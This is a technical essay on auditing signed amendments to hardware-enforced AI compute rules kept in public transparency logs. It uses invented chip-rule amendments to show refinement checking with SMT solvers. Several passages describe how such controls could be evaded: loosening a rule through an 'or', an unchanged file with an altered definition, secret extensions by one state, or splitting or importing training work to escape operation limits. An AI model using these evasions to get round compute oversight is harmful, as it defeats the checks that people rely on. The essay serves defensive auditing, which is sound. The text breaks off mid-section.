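# Recognizing a harmful approval among publicly logged AI safety specifications

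## What a public log of approvals proves, and what it leaves open

A specification is a formal statement of what a system may and may not do. Several proposals for AI safety would put specifications into hardware, so that an AI chip runs a program only if the program meets the current specification. A signing authority, whose signature the chips accept, would issue the specification and amend it as technology changes. One bad amendment could then weaken every chip that accepts it. To guard against this, the authority could record each approval in a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of signed entries whose completeness and order anyone can check cryptographically. An approval here means a signed log entry that permits the use of a specification, or of a program that checks proofs. Such logs already exist for web certificates and software releases, but a log for AI safety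 specifications is still only a proposal.

Such a log would prove that the authority approved a particular text and where that approval falls in the sequence, but not that the text keeps chips from doing harm. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines the content of the entries, has to find out whether it does.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and provable contracts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that testing can reveal bad behaviour but never show that none remains. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three parts. The world model describes the AI system's surroundings mathematically, in enough detail to predict what would follow from a given output. The safety specification defines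 which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee, which is at best a formal proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and otherwise something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The words "relative to the world model" are an important qualification, because a proof can contain no mistakes even when the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. They also calculate how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

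Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow properties, such as that a robot will not collide with anything. "Never give harmful advice" is far harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on a wide range of facts about the world, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. Under the framework, a specification should also encode society's own criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The choice of specification is therefore partly political, and somebody has to have the authority to make it.

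A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had described how hardware might enforce guarantees of this sort. Their scheme is built on provable contracts, in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. A graphics processor would not run code that arrives without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety. The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check even though they can be extremely hard to find. The proof checker for Metamath, a formal proof system, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, and people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let AI write the checker.

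Not having to read the program or its proof saves people a great deal of effort, but it also means that if the specification is loose or the checker is faulty, nothing else would catch the error. The specification and the checker are the two items that an authority would approve and a log would record.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a second device, the provable meta-contract, which is secure hardware that controls how other contracts are created and changed. It could prescribe a procedure, such as a vote, or constrain content, for instance by requiring every contract to obey local law or, at the highest level, basic human values. A chip can enforce a voting rule by counting signatures, but to enforce a rule about content it would need a formal definition of a good amendment, which nobody has.

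### Who would sign, and why the signatures should be public

Three 2025 reports commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describe how AI chips could enforce updatable rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can block computations that break the rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set those rules.

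*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sketches a basic arrangement for international use. The approvers are major states or blocs, and the manufacturer builds their public keys into the guarantee processor. Every approver must sign a change of rules. Each update expires after a limited period, perhaps three months, and the device then locks down unless its owner has installed a newer one. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version, so that one state cannot lock down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

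*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives pseudocode for a more general rule, in which any *k* of *n* signers suffice. The processor computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then skips unknown signers and duplicates, checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. It never checks what the firmware does. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of *k*, so a log entry that looks administrative may affect who can approve every later update.

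Dalrymple's original idea for this hardware included rules that limit future rules, which might let the chip reject bad content by itself. Petrie and colleagues judge this most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. It would take a formal language for rules, exact definitions of notions like "backdoor" in that language, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change and that would have to be right the first time. They also doubt that the people with power over the rules would choose to limit themselves. Dalrymple co-wrote that report but, speaking as Davidad in *flexHEG*, a talk on the same hardware, still lists the ability to rule out future policies irreversibly as a requirement. Aarne and Petrie consider one such limit, a ratchet, easier to build, but their version only lets rules become more permissive. It would protect chip owners from oppressive rules but would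 not stop an amendment that permits too much. For now, then, people have to judge the content of the rules, and they need to be able to see that content to do so.

Anyone can prove that a party signed an update by producing the signature. It is much harder to show that the party did not sign some other update, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state might exploit this. If one approver, or a few, can sign extensions, they could agree with the other approvers on a stricter ruleset, then secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a stricter version exists.

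Software publishers face the same threat on a smaller scale. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* describes Sigsum, a minimal log meant to expose unexpected uses of a signing key, such as a malicious but correctly signed update that goes only to selected victims. To apply this remedy, AI chips would refuse any approval, including an extension, that comes without proof that it was logged. Nobody could then use a secret signature without publishing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest other remedies that would combine well with a log, including signing devices that number everything they sign.

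Publication also benefits the owners of the chips. Davidad wants the hardware to restrict computation only under openly disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut a customer down. The one exception in the talk is for confidential data that a policy uses in evaluations. This exception is reasonable, but it would leave auditors with entries they can read only in part.

None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and puts on-chip counting of operations in the class "requires R&D", for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Legislation is not heading toward such hardware either. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the American bill under negotiation in November 2026 as a response to chip smuggling, with location checks and inspections as possible remedies.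 ARIA has also changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) says that its programme on guaranteed safety will expand its general mathematical tools instead of paying for specialised AI systems to use them. Evidence about auditing a log of approvals therefore has to come from systems that record other things.

### How a transparency log works, and four ways to verify one

The operator of a log hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry lies under a given root. It consists of the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry up to the root, about twenty of them in a log of a million entries. Anyone can use these hashes and the entry to recompute the root and check that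 it matches. A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unaltered and in the same order, with additions only at the end. It is also a short list of hashes, from which anyone can recompute both the old root and the new one. An operator who has deleted or rewritten an entry cannot produce a valid consistency proof without breaking the hash function.

What does it mean, then, to verify a log? transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four levels:

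1. checking that an entry is in the log;
2. checking that a new checkpoint is consistent with the earlier ones;
3. checking that all users see the same entries;
4. checking the entries themselves for evidence of wrongdoing.

Level three is necessary because a dishonest operator could keep two logs, each consistent with its own past, and show auditors the clean one. Independent witnesses guard against this by comparing checkpoints. Levels one to three test the operator, and if people carry them out in full, nobody has to trust the operator. Only level four tests the entries. Because "lies can also be recorded in logs," transparency.dev considers level four arguably the most important check and warns that it is easy to stop before reaching it and believe the log has been verified.

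Standard software libraries can handle the first three levels because they process every entry the same way. Level four depends on what an entry means and who can tell whether it is true. In the checksum database for the Go programming language, anyone can check that no version of a module appears with two different hashes. In the firmware log of the USB armory, a small security computer, anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result. But only the owner of a domain can tell whether a web certificate for it is genuine.

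A harmful approval is harder to deal with than any of these. A forged certificate makes a false claim, and its victim can object. When an authority approves a bad specification, the log entry is true, because the authority did approve it with its own keys, and there is no owner to object. The signature is not evidence that the approved text does what it should, so the auditor has to judge the text itself.

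The same limit applies to evidence from the chips. Attestation is a device's signed statement about the code it is running. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation alone cannot guarantee that the code is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. A chip can correctly attest that it runs the latest approved ruleset even if that ruleset is flawed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a system that records AI policy decisions, similarly acknowledges that logging can support an oversight process but does not by itself satisfy anyone's oversight obligations.

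Auditors also need time to catch a harmful approval before it is used. transparency.dev compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which stop a theft only if somebody is watching at the time and otherwise help to reconstruct it. Auditors have to download the whole log, because a log cannot prove that a search returned every relevant entry. If updates came every few months, auditors might have weeks to study each one. But Davidad would like policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities can respond to an AI emergency, and nobody can study a specification properly in that time. Chips could ignore each new approval until it had been in the log for, say, a week, but that would defeat the purpose of emergency updates. A compromise might be to accept emergency restrictions at once and delay everything else, but chips would then need a way to distinguish restrictions from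 other updates.

### A chip rule and two amendments

The following example is invented. A chip runs a job *j* only if three conditions hold: the job has a licence, it uses at most 10^25 operations, and the licence is at most 30 days old. Written as a formula, the specification is

```
permit(j) = licensed(j) and ops(j) ≤ 10^25 and age(j) ≤ 30
```

These elements come from real rules and proposals. Ansari notes that under the EU's AI Act, extra duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the Act does not forbid training them. Petrie and colleagues list a requirement for an unexpired licence to run large computations among the rules their hardware could enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that a chip could check such a licence without a network connection.

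Even this short formula depends on a world model to define *ops(j)* when thousands of chips share a job, because the formula doesn't include the rules for counting operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each chip keep a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. A single running total would count some operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, and a second performs 1,000 on the result and sends it back, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. Data from outside the cluster could also conceal earlier computation, so the scheme requires either an audited explanation of where the data came from or a long delay before use.

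Suppose now that five states hold signing keys and any four can approve an amendment. In March they approve amendment A, which shortens the permitted age of a licence:

```
permit(j) = licensed(j) and ops(j) ≤ 10^25 and age(j) ≤ 14
```

Operators may object to more frequent renewals, but the change is harmless for safety purposes because every job that A permits was already permitted. This relation between a new specification and an old one is called refinement.

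Suppose instead that in March they approve amendment B, with a note explaining that it spares small jobs the monthly renewal:

```
permit(j) = licensed(j) and (ops(j) ≤ 10^25 or age(j) ≤ 30)
```

The formula does exempt small jobs from the renewal, but it also removes the size limit for any job with a fresh licence. For example, a job of 10^27 operations, a hundred times the old maximum, will run under a licence that is ten days old.

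| Check | Amendment A | Amendment B |
|---|---|---|
| Four valid signatures | yes | yes |
| Valid inclusion proof | yes | yes |
| Valid consistency proof | yes | yes |
| All users see the same entry | yes | yes |
| Permits 10^27 operations under a ten-day-old licence | no | yes |

The first four rows involve hashes, keys and checkpoints. Only for the last row does anyone have to evaluate the formula.

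A meta-contract under which a new specification may never permit what the old one forbade would make the chips reject B automatically and still accept A. It would also block every deliberate relaxation, and some relaxations have serious advocates. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations, on the grounds that a fixed number goes out of date as training runs grow. An authority that wanted to follow that advice would need a way to bypass the meta-contract, and the same bypass could let B through. Four signers who read the explanatory note but not the formula would have approved B in good faith.

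## What an auditor needs in each log entry, and how to sort the changes

To object to amendment B, an auditor has to show that something the authority asserted is false. The signatures don't help, because they only show that four states approved the text. The *Claimant Model*, in the documentation for the open-source transparency log program Trillian, explains how to work out what an entry asserts and who could disprove it.

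### The Claimant Model

A claimant makes a claim. A believer relies on the claim to do something it would not do if the claim were false. A verifier can check whether the claim is true and reports false ones to an arbiter, who can act on the report. With web certificates, the claimant is a certificate authority, which claims that it has permission to certify a certain key for a certain domain. The browser is the believer, and it connects because it accepts the claim. The domain's owner can verify the claim, and the browser's vendor is the arbiter, which can remove the authority from its trusted list.

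In a log of AI safety specifications, the signing authority would be the claimant, the chips would be the believers, and auditors would be the verifiers. Who could be the arbiter is less clear. In Aarne and Petrie's sketch, the signers control the rules and nobody has authority over them, so they would hear complaints against themselves. This is a serious gap. Google TrustFabric's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a set of questions for people who build logs, warns that a log gives no confidence unless somebody verifies every entry and a bad entry has consequences.

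Under the model, the claimant must also sign the data that carries the claim, and a reader must be able to reconstruct the claim from that data alone. The claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible finding would prove it wrong. "We approve this specification" is a poor claim by this standard. It is true of any text the authority signs, so nothing in the text could refute it. The authority has to assert something about the text itself.

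### Four claims in one approval

A claim can have several parts, as long as somebody is able to verify each of them. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* works through the case of a phone maker that logs its software updates. Each entry amounts to three claims: that the update has a certain hash, that no other update has the same version number, and that the update works correctly and has no known attack vectors. A specification needs one more, because so much depends on how it compares with the rules already in force. Suppose the original chip rule is version 6. By approving version 7 as a tightening of it, the authority would claim that

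1. the text has the hash that the authority published;
2. no other approved text is numbered version 7;
3. the text refines version 6;
4. the text is safe.

Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the entry. But if a thief made the entry with stolen keys, the hash will still match, and only the authority can say that it never meant to publish the text. The phone maker in the guide has its security team compare every logged hash with the company's own release records, and each signing state could do the same. The version number is easier to check, since anyone with the whole log can look for a duplicate.

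An auditor can refute the claim of refinement with a single case that the new text permits and the old one forbids. For amendment B, the job of 10^27 operations under a ten-day-old licence is enough. Finding such a case may take a long search, but anyone can then confirm it by evaluating two formulas, whoever found it. An authority that relaxes a rule on purpose cannot claim refinement, but it can make a narrower claim, such as that the only newly permitted jobs are those between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. One newly permitted job outside that range would refute this claim.

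The claim that the text is safe is much harder to refute. An auditor would have to show a harmful job that the text permits, and other people would have to agree that it is harmful. In the phone example, a security company looks for malware, which Google TrustFabric describes as slow manual work that skips some versions. An authority can make the auditor's task easier by stating what it means by "safe" as a claim that somebody could disprove, such as "No training run exceeds 10^25 operations in total, however the operator divides it."

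If chips ignored each approval for a week and nobody objected, that would show only that nobody had found a fault in that time. Trillian's documentation distinguishes believers who act at once and leave verification for later from those who wait for it, with more waiting expected as the stakes rise. But it describes the truth of a claim as a degree of confidence, which new evidence can change at any time.

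### Why nobody owns the right answer

A domain's owner can spot a bad certificate by comparing the certificates in the log with the ones they requested, without needing a theory of what makes a certificate good. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, analysed this system formally, starting with the web before logs. Holding certificate authorities to account then required an outside validator that was always online and that every client trusted, which is unrealistic. Logs help because they spread the validator's work over many parties.

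A safety specification can't be divided this way. The same text applies to every chip, and no signer, chip owner or member of the public has private knowledge that settles whether it is right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, finds a similar difficulty in ordinary software, where there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A programmer who wants a function to remove duplicates from a list can at least ask the one person who will use it. A chip rule affects the signing states, the companies that own the chips and anyone a dangerous model might hurt, and they want different things.

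Expert review helps, but it can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri gives the example of a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, but didn't require the result to include every common element. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore have satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", and an automated test found the gap.

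### What an entry must contain

Existing logs get by with short entries because they make modest claims. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes entries with four items: a module's hash, the type of hash, the package name and the version number. That is enough to support the claim that a given file is a given official module. The log for Google's Pixel phones is similar, and Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that the company audits its code before it publishes an entry, so that owners who find their phone's image in the log can trust that it passed. An auditor of specifications is there to question the authority's own review, and therefore needs the material to repeat it. Each entry should commit the authority to

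- the full text of the specification;
- every definition that the text imports, and every definition that those import in turn;
- the world model, with all the assumptions on which proofs rely;
- the exact version of the proof checker, since two versions may disagree about the same proof;
- the build recipe, which lists the source code, compiler and settings that produced the checker;
- the earlier entry that this one replaces;
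- the reason for the change.

Each entry should name its predecessor, even though the log already fixes the order of entries, because a new version may refine a specification that is no longer in force. Suppose version 4 was loose, versions 5 and 6 tightened it, and version 7 refines only version 4. An authority could truthfully present version 7 as a refinement of an earlier specification while loosening the rule that chips currently follow. The auditor should therefore check that the named predecessor is the version in force.

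The reason given for a change is something the auditor can test. The note to amendment B explains why B newly permits small jobs but not why it also permits large ones, so an auditor could reject B without any view on how large a training run should be.

An entry can commit to a text by including its hash, but an auditor can't recover the text from the hash. In Sigsum's *Use-case specific claimant models*, the publisher of software that anyone can rebuild also claims that readers can use the hash to locate the source code and build information, but somebody still has to keep those files. Rekor, the public log of the open-source software signing project Sigstore, no longer stores the signed documents its entries refer to, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises users to keep them next to the software. This makes sense for a busy log, but if the text of a safety specification went missing, chips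 could be obeying a rule that no auditor can read. Specifications are small enough, and approvals probably rare enough, for the log to store the texts themselves.

### How an unchanged file can change its meaning

Suppose the authority keeps the original chip rule in a file called `permit.spec`, which imports the definition of *ops(j)* from another file, `counting.def`. In version 6, the second file reads

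```
ops(j) = operations in j
         + operations in all earlier jobs whose results j uses
```

Version 7 leaves `permit.spec` exactly as it was. Only `counting.def` is different:

```
ops(j) = operations in j
```

An operator wants to train a model with 10^27 operations and splits the work into a hundred jobs of 10^25, each of which continues from the saved results of the one before. Under version 6, the second job counts as 2 × 10^25 operations, so the chips block it. Under version 7, every job counts as 10^25, which is exactly the limit, so all hundred run. The authority may have an innocent reason for the change, since the new count is much easier to compute.

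An auditor who compares the two versions of `permit.spec` will find the same bytes and hash, and may conclude that version 7 trivially refines version 6. If the entry committed only to that file, the log would contain no trace of the change. To prevent this, the authority can record a combined hash that covers `permit.spec` and everything it imports, directly or indirectly. The auditor should also expand the defined terms in both versions until only basic terms remain, then compare the results. The second of the hundred jobs is then an obvious counterexample to the claim that version 7 refines version 6.

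Mathematicians have the same problem when someone submits a proof of a statement that looks right but rests on altered definitions. *Comparator* is a tool for such cses, built for the proof checker Lean. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement to prove, and the other party supplies a file with the proof. Comparator confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. It then checks the proof with Lean's kernel, the trusted core of the checker, and can also use a second, independent kernel. These checks assume that the trusted file and its imports are trustworthy. An auditor would therefore have to put the predecessor's definitions in the trusted file and the new ones in the other. Any altered definition would then show up as a mismatch, though the tool cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless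 ones.

Comparator also lets a statement leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and Lean's documentation warns that this invites cheating. A solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false could fill the gap with the hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. A specification that left *licensed(j)* for a licensing office to define later would have a similar flaw, because the office could define every job as licensed. An auditor should treat such an entry as unfinished.

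### Why auditors should download every entry

According to Trillian's documentation, the purpose of a log is discoverability, meaning that whoever can verify a claim must be able to find it without a tip from those who relied on it. Search services are a weak substitute for the full list. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments with 6,000 randomly chosen domains, in which no certificate search service returned complete results for all the domains. The services missed between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of the relevant certificates. In their own 52-day trial in 2020, Sun and colleagues found 14 potential faults in six services. One service was case-sensitive, so a lowercase search for a domain would miss a certificate with mixed-case letters in the name.

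These were mostly ordinary bugs. With a log of specifications, the auditor may also not know what to search for. A search for changes to the size limit would miss the new `counting.def`, and probably also an entry that lowers the number of signatures needed for the next approval.

People use search services because some logs are enormous. Certificate logs took in about 15 million new records a day in 2022. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the company's developers could not watch the older version of Rekor for misuse of their signing identity because they had to read the entire log, and their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. The new version serves entries in bundles of 256, which makes a scan roughly a hundred times faster, so a single worker can keep up.

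A log of specifications would be much smaller than Google's archived log of Android app releases, which has 1,797,152 entries and which Google publishes as two files. Even if an authority approved a new specification every ten minutes, as Davidad would like to be possible, the log would gain only about 53,000 entries a year, few enough for any auditor to download.

### What identity monitoring detects

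Sigstore's rekor-monitor can already scan a log for unexpected signatures. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in December 2025, describes the tool, which the firm was then preparing for production use. It checks that nobody has altered old entries and searches new ones for identities or key fingerprints that the user has listed. The maintainer of a Python package, for example, receives a notice whenever the package's identity signs something. If the maintainer does not recognise the release, somebody has probably compromised the release process.

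Each signing state could run a similar monitor and compare every alert with its own signing records. This would expose a stolen key quickly, as long as chips refuse unlogged approvals.

Amendment B would set off the same alerts, but four states would recognise their own signatures and take no further action. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* notes that when a log records signatures, the owner of the key is both claimant and verifier. This makes sense as a protection against theft, where the owner is the victim. But the same document lists many other reasons a claimant may make a false claim, including software bugs, human error, greed and pressure from a third party. In most of these cases, the owner would recognise the signature as genuine.

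Attackers can sometimes pass identity checks too. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for signed build records, reported that in May 2026 attackers published 84 harmful software packages with valid records under the rightful publisher's identity. Its analysis suggests that an alert for releases from failed builds would still have exposed the packages within minutes. There was a discrepancy to look for because the publisher had not meant to release them. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". Amendment B has the right origin, and the authority intended to approve it.

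### Matching each change to a check

An auditor can begin by comparing each part of the new entry with the same part of its predecessor. One entry may change several parts at once, for example by shortening the age of licences and dropping earlier jobs from the count. The auditor should then check each change separately, and afterwards compare the two specifications as a whole, with all definitions written out.

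Changes to assumptions are easy to misread. Adding a condition to the chip rule with "and" makes the rule stricter, but adding an assumption to the world model means more programs will pass, because a proof no longer has to cover the situations that the assumption excludes. Changes to the checker need a different kind of review, because chips may accept more proofs even when the specification is identical.

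| What changed | Example | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Amendment B replaces an "and" with an "or" | Search for a job that the new rule permits and the old one forbids |
| Assumption | The world model now assumes that no outside data enters the cluster | List the situations that the new model excludes, and find out whether they can occur |
| Definition | *ops(j)* no longer includes earlier jobs | Write out the definition wherever a rule uses it, then search for a counterexample |
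| Constant | The size limit rises from 10^25 to 10^26 | Work out whether the new value permits more, then recompute it from its stated derivation |
| Checker source | A new version compares formulas by a faster method | Review the changed code, and test whether the checker accepts proofs of false statements |
| Checker binary | The source is the same but the program file has a new hash | Rebuild the program from its recipe and compare the hashes |

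## Checking that a new specification is at least as strict as the old one

A careful reader can find the fault in amendment B because the chip rule has only three conditions. A real specification might have hundreds, spread over many files. An auditor could run a few thousand sample jobs through both versions, but the sample may miss a job that the old version forbids and the new one allows. If the rules are in a suitable language, a program can check every possible job at once. It will either find such a job or prove that none exists.

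### Turning strictness into a query

Let New(x) mean that the new specification permits x, and let Old(x) mean the same for the baseline, the earlier, trusted specification with which the auditor compares it. Here x stands for a job together with everything the rules mention about it, such as its size and the age of its licence. The new specification refines the baseline if

```
∀x. New(x) ⇒ Old(x)
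```

In words, for every x, if the new specification permits x, then so does the old one. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Refinement therefore fails exactly when some x satisfies

```
New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x)
```

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A claim about all jobs has become a search for one job. An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program for such searches. It takes a formula about numbers, strings and true-or-false values, and looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, the formula is satisfiable, and the values describe a counterexample, meaning a concrete case that the new specification permits and the baseline forbids. If the solver establishes that no values will do, the formula is unsatisfiable and refinement holds for every job, including those nobody thought of testing. The solver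 may also run out of time, in which case the auditor has learned nothing either way.

### An emergency exception

Suppose the authority worries that the size limit could hold up urgent research during a pandemic. It proposes amendment C, in which *emergency(j)* is true if job *j* runs during an emergency that the authority has declared:

```
permit(j) = licensed(j) and age(j) ≤ 30
            and (ops(j) ≤ 10^25 or emergency(j))
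```

The auditor joins this formula to the negation of the original chip rule:

```
licensed(j) and age(j) ≤ 30
and (ops(j) ≤ 10^25 or emergency(j))
and not (licensed(j) and ops(j) ≤ 10^25 and age(j) ≤ 30)
```

The first line requires a valid licence, so the old rule can forbid the job only because of its size. That means *ops(j)* is above 10^25, and the second line can then hold only in an emergency. The whole query reduces to

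```
licensed(j) and age(j) ≤ 30 and ops(j) > 10^25 and emergency(j)
```

This is easy to satisfy. A solver could return a licensed job of 10^27 operations, with a ten-day-old licence, during an emergency.

A solver can return any values that satisfy the query, so it could also return a job of 10^25 + 1 operations, which looks like a rounding error. The auditor should repeat the query with an extra condition, such as *ops(j)* ≥ 10^27, to see how large a job the exception allows. In amendment C, the exception has no upper limit.

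If the signers say that the exception covers only emergency jobs of up to 10^26 operations, the auditor can test that statement too. Let Declared(x) describe the jobs that the authority admits to newly permitting. The query becomes

```
New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x) ∧ ¬Declared(x)
```

and the job of 10^27 operations still satisfies it, so the statement is false.

Amendment D also concerns emergencies, but it lowers the limit while they last:

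```
permit(j) = licensed(j) and age(j) ≤ 30
            and (if emergency(j) then ops(j) ≤ 10^24
                                 else ops(j) ≤ 10^25)
```

As before, a counterexample would need a valid licence and more than 10^25 operations. The new rule allows at most 10^24 operations in an emergency and at most 10^25 at any other time, so both cases lead to a contradiction. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and D refines the original rule. This holds no matter who declares emergencies or how often, because the solver tried both values of *emergency(j)*.

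Chips could use the same test to tell emergency restrictions from other updates. They would apply D immediately and hold C for a week. The authority could attach a proof that the query is unsatisfiable, so a chip would only have to check the proof instead of running a solver.

### Comparing access policies at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, lets customers run this kind of comparison on access policies, the rules that determine who may read a file or start a server. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documents a function that compares a customer's existing policy with an updated one. The function returns PASS if the update allows no new access and FAIL if it "might allow new access". A FAIL response also lists reasons and can identify the statements responsible. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, customers can run the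 check while they edit a policy. The editor highlights any statement that grants new access, and the customer revises the policy until the check finds no new access.

AWS also publishes reference policies that customers can submit in place of the existing policy, so that the check compares the new policy with a fixed limit on what it may allow. An auditor could likewise compare each new specification with a fixed one, such as the first version the signing states agreed on.

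FAIL means only that a policy might allow new access, so a customer can't treat it as proof that it does. An analysis is sound if every pass is correct, and complete if every failure corresponds to a real violation. Zelkova, AWS's tool for translating policies in this language into solver queries, answers about a billion queries a day and is sound but not complete. For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because a false pass could let a harmful approval through, while a false alarm takes up some of an auditor's time.

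AWS has a tool for Cedar, a newer policy language, that is both sound and complete. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes how the tool compares two sets of policies. It looks for a request that only the new set allows and for one that only the old set allows. Together, the results show whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The table applies the same method to the chip rule and adds Amendment E, which raises the size limit to 10^26 operations and shortens the permitted age of a licence to 14 days.

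| Amendment | A newly permitted job | A newly forbidden job | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: licences last 14 days | none | 10^24 operations, 20-day-old licence | less permissive |
| B: "or" replaces "and" | 10^27 operations, 10-day-old licence | none | more permissive |
| C: no size limit in emergencies | 10^27 operations in an emergency | none | more permissive |
| D: lower limit in emergencies | none | 5 × 10^24 operations in an emergency | less permissive |
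| E: higher limit, shorter licences | 5 × 10^25 operations, 10-day-old licence | 10^24 operations, 20-day-old licence | incomparable |

An authority could truthfully announce that amendment E tightens the licence rules. The verdict "incomparable" would prompt an auditor to look for what the amendment also loosens.

The second direction can also expose mistakes unrelated to safety. In AWS's worked example, a photo-sharing site lets people view their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits this policy into three shorter ones, including one that forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the result is less permissive, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. The developer moves the privacy condition into the policy on image files, and the tool then reports that the old and new versions are equivalent.

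### How far to trust a pass

A solver works on a translation of the policy into a formula, so an error in the translation could make a loose policy look strict. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a version of the Cedar translation with a correctness proof machine-checked in Lean. This version also converts the solver's output back into a concrete request, and the proofs cover that step too. During development, the proofs exposed subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas and passes errors along.

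Torlak used the framework to verify five analyses from a service at AWS. One of them, *verifyImplies*, is the strictness check. Given two sets of policies, it either proves that the second allows everything the first allows or returns a request that the first allows and the second doesn't. Cedar's documentation describes the corresponding Lean function the same way. An auditor therefore has to enter the new specification first and the baseline second, because amendment C would pass if the order were reversed.

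The framework took about 660 hours to build, three-quarters of them spent on proofs. After that, writing and proving all five analyses took one working day. Torlak then ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight, namely redundant policies and policies that had no effect because another policy already covered the same requests. These applications have between 2 and 15 policies each, so the times don't indicate how long queries would take for a specification that includes a detailed world model.

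The proofs do not cover two parts of the chain. First, Torlak assumes that the SMT solver and 566 lines of code for using it are correct. If the solver wrongly reports that a query is unsatisfiable, the analysis returns a pass. A wrong counterexample is less harmful, because anyone can detect the error by evaluating both policies on it. Auditors should therefore focus their suspicion on passes, and could repeat the query with a solver from a different team. Second, AWS runs a Rust translation of the verified Lean code. Engineers compare the two versions every day on random inputs, which makes differences unlikely but does not rule them out.

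### Specifications with assumptions

The chip rule applies to every job. Many safety specifications would apply only under certain conditions, because the proofs behind them rely on assumptions about the world. Such a specification has an assumption A and a guarantee G, and requires only that G hold whenever A does:

```
A ⇒ G
```

In engineering, an assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Suppose the old contract for a cluster of chips is "If every chip reports its operations, then no training run exceeds 10^25 operations." The authority replaces it with "If every chip reports its operations and no outside data enters the cluster, then no training run exceeds 10^25 operations." The new contract is weaker, though it looks more careful, because it no longer limits training runs when outside data enters the cluster.

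Suppose an operator uses 10^25 operations on a model elsewhere, copies the saved results into the cluster and uses another 10^25 there. Every chip reports correctly. The run has used 2 × 10^25 operations, which violates the old contract. The operator still complies with the new contract, because outside data has entered the cluster, making the contract's assumption false and its guarantee inapplicable. The authority weakened the specification by strengthening its assumption.

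The query from the chip rule would catch this if the auditor entered each contract as a single formula. It is more informative to check the two parts separately, using the rule that Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give for contracts in general:

```
(A_old ⇒ A_new)  and  (A_old ∧ G_new ⇒ G_old)
```

The new contract must apply wherever the old one did, and in those cases it must guarantee at least as much. Each half gives the auditor a query:

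```
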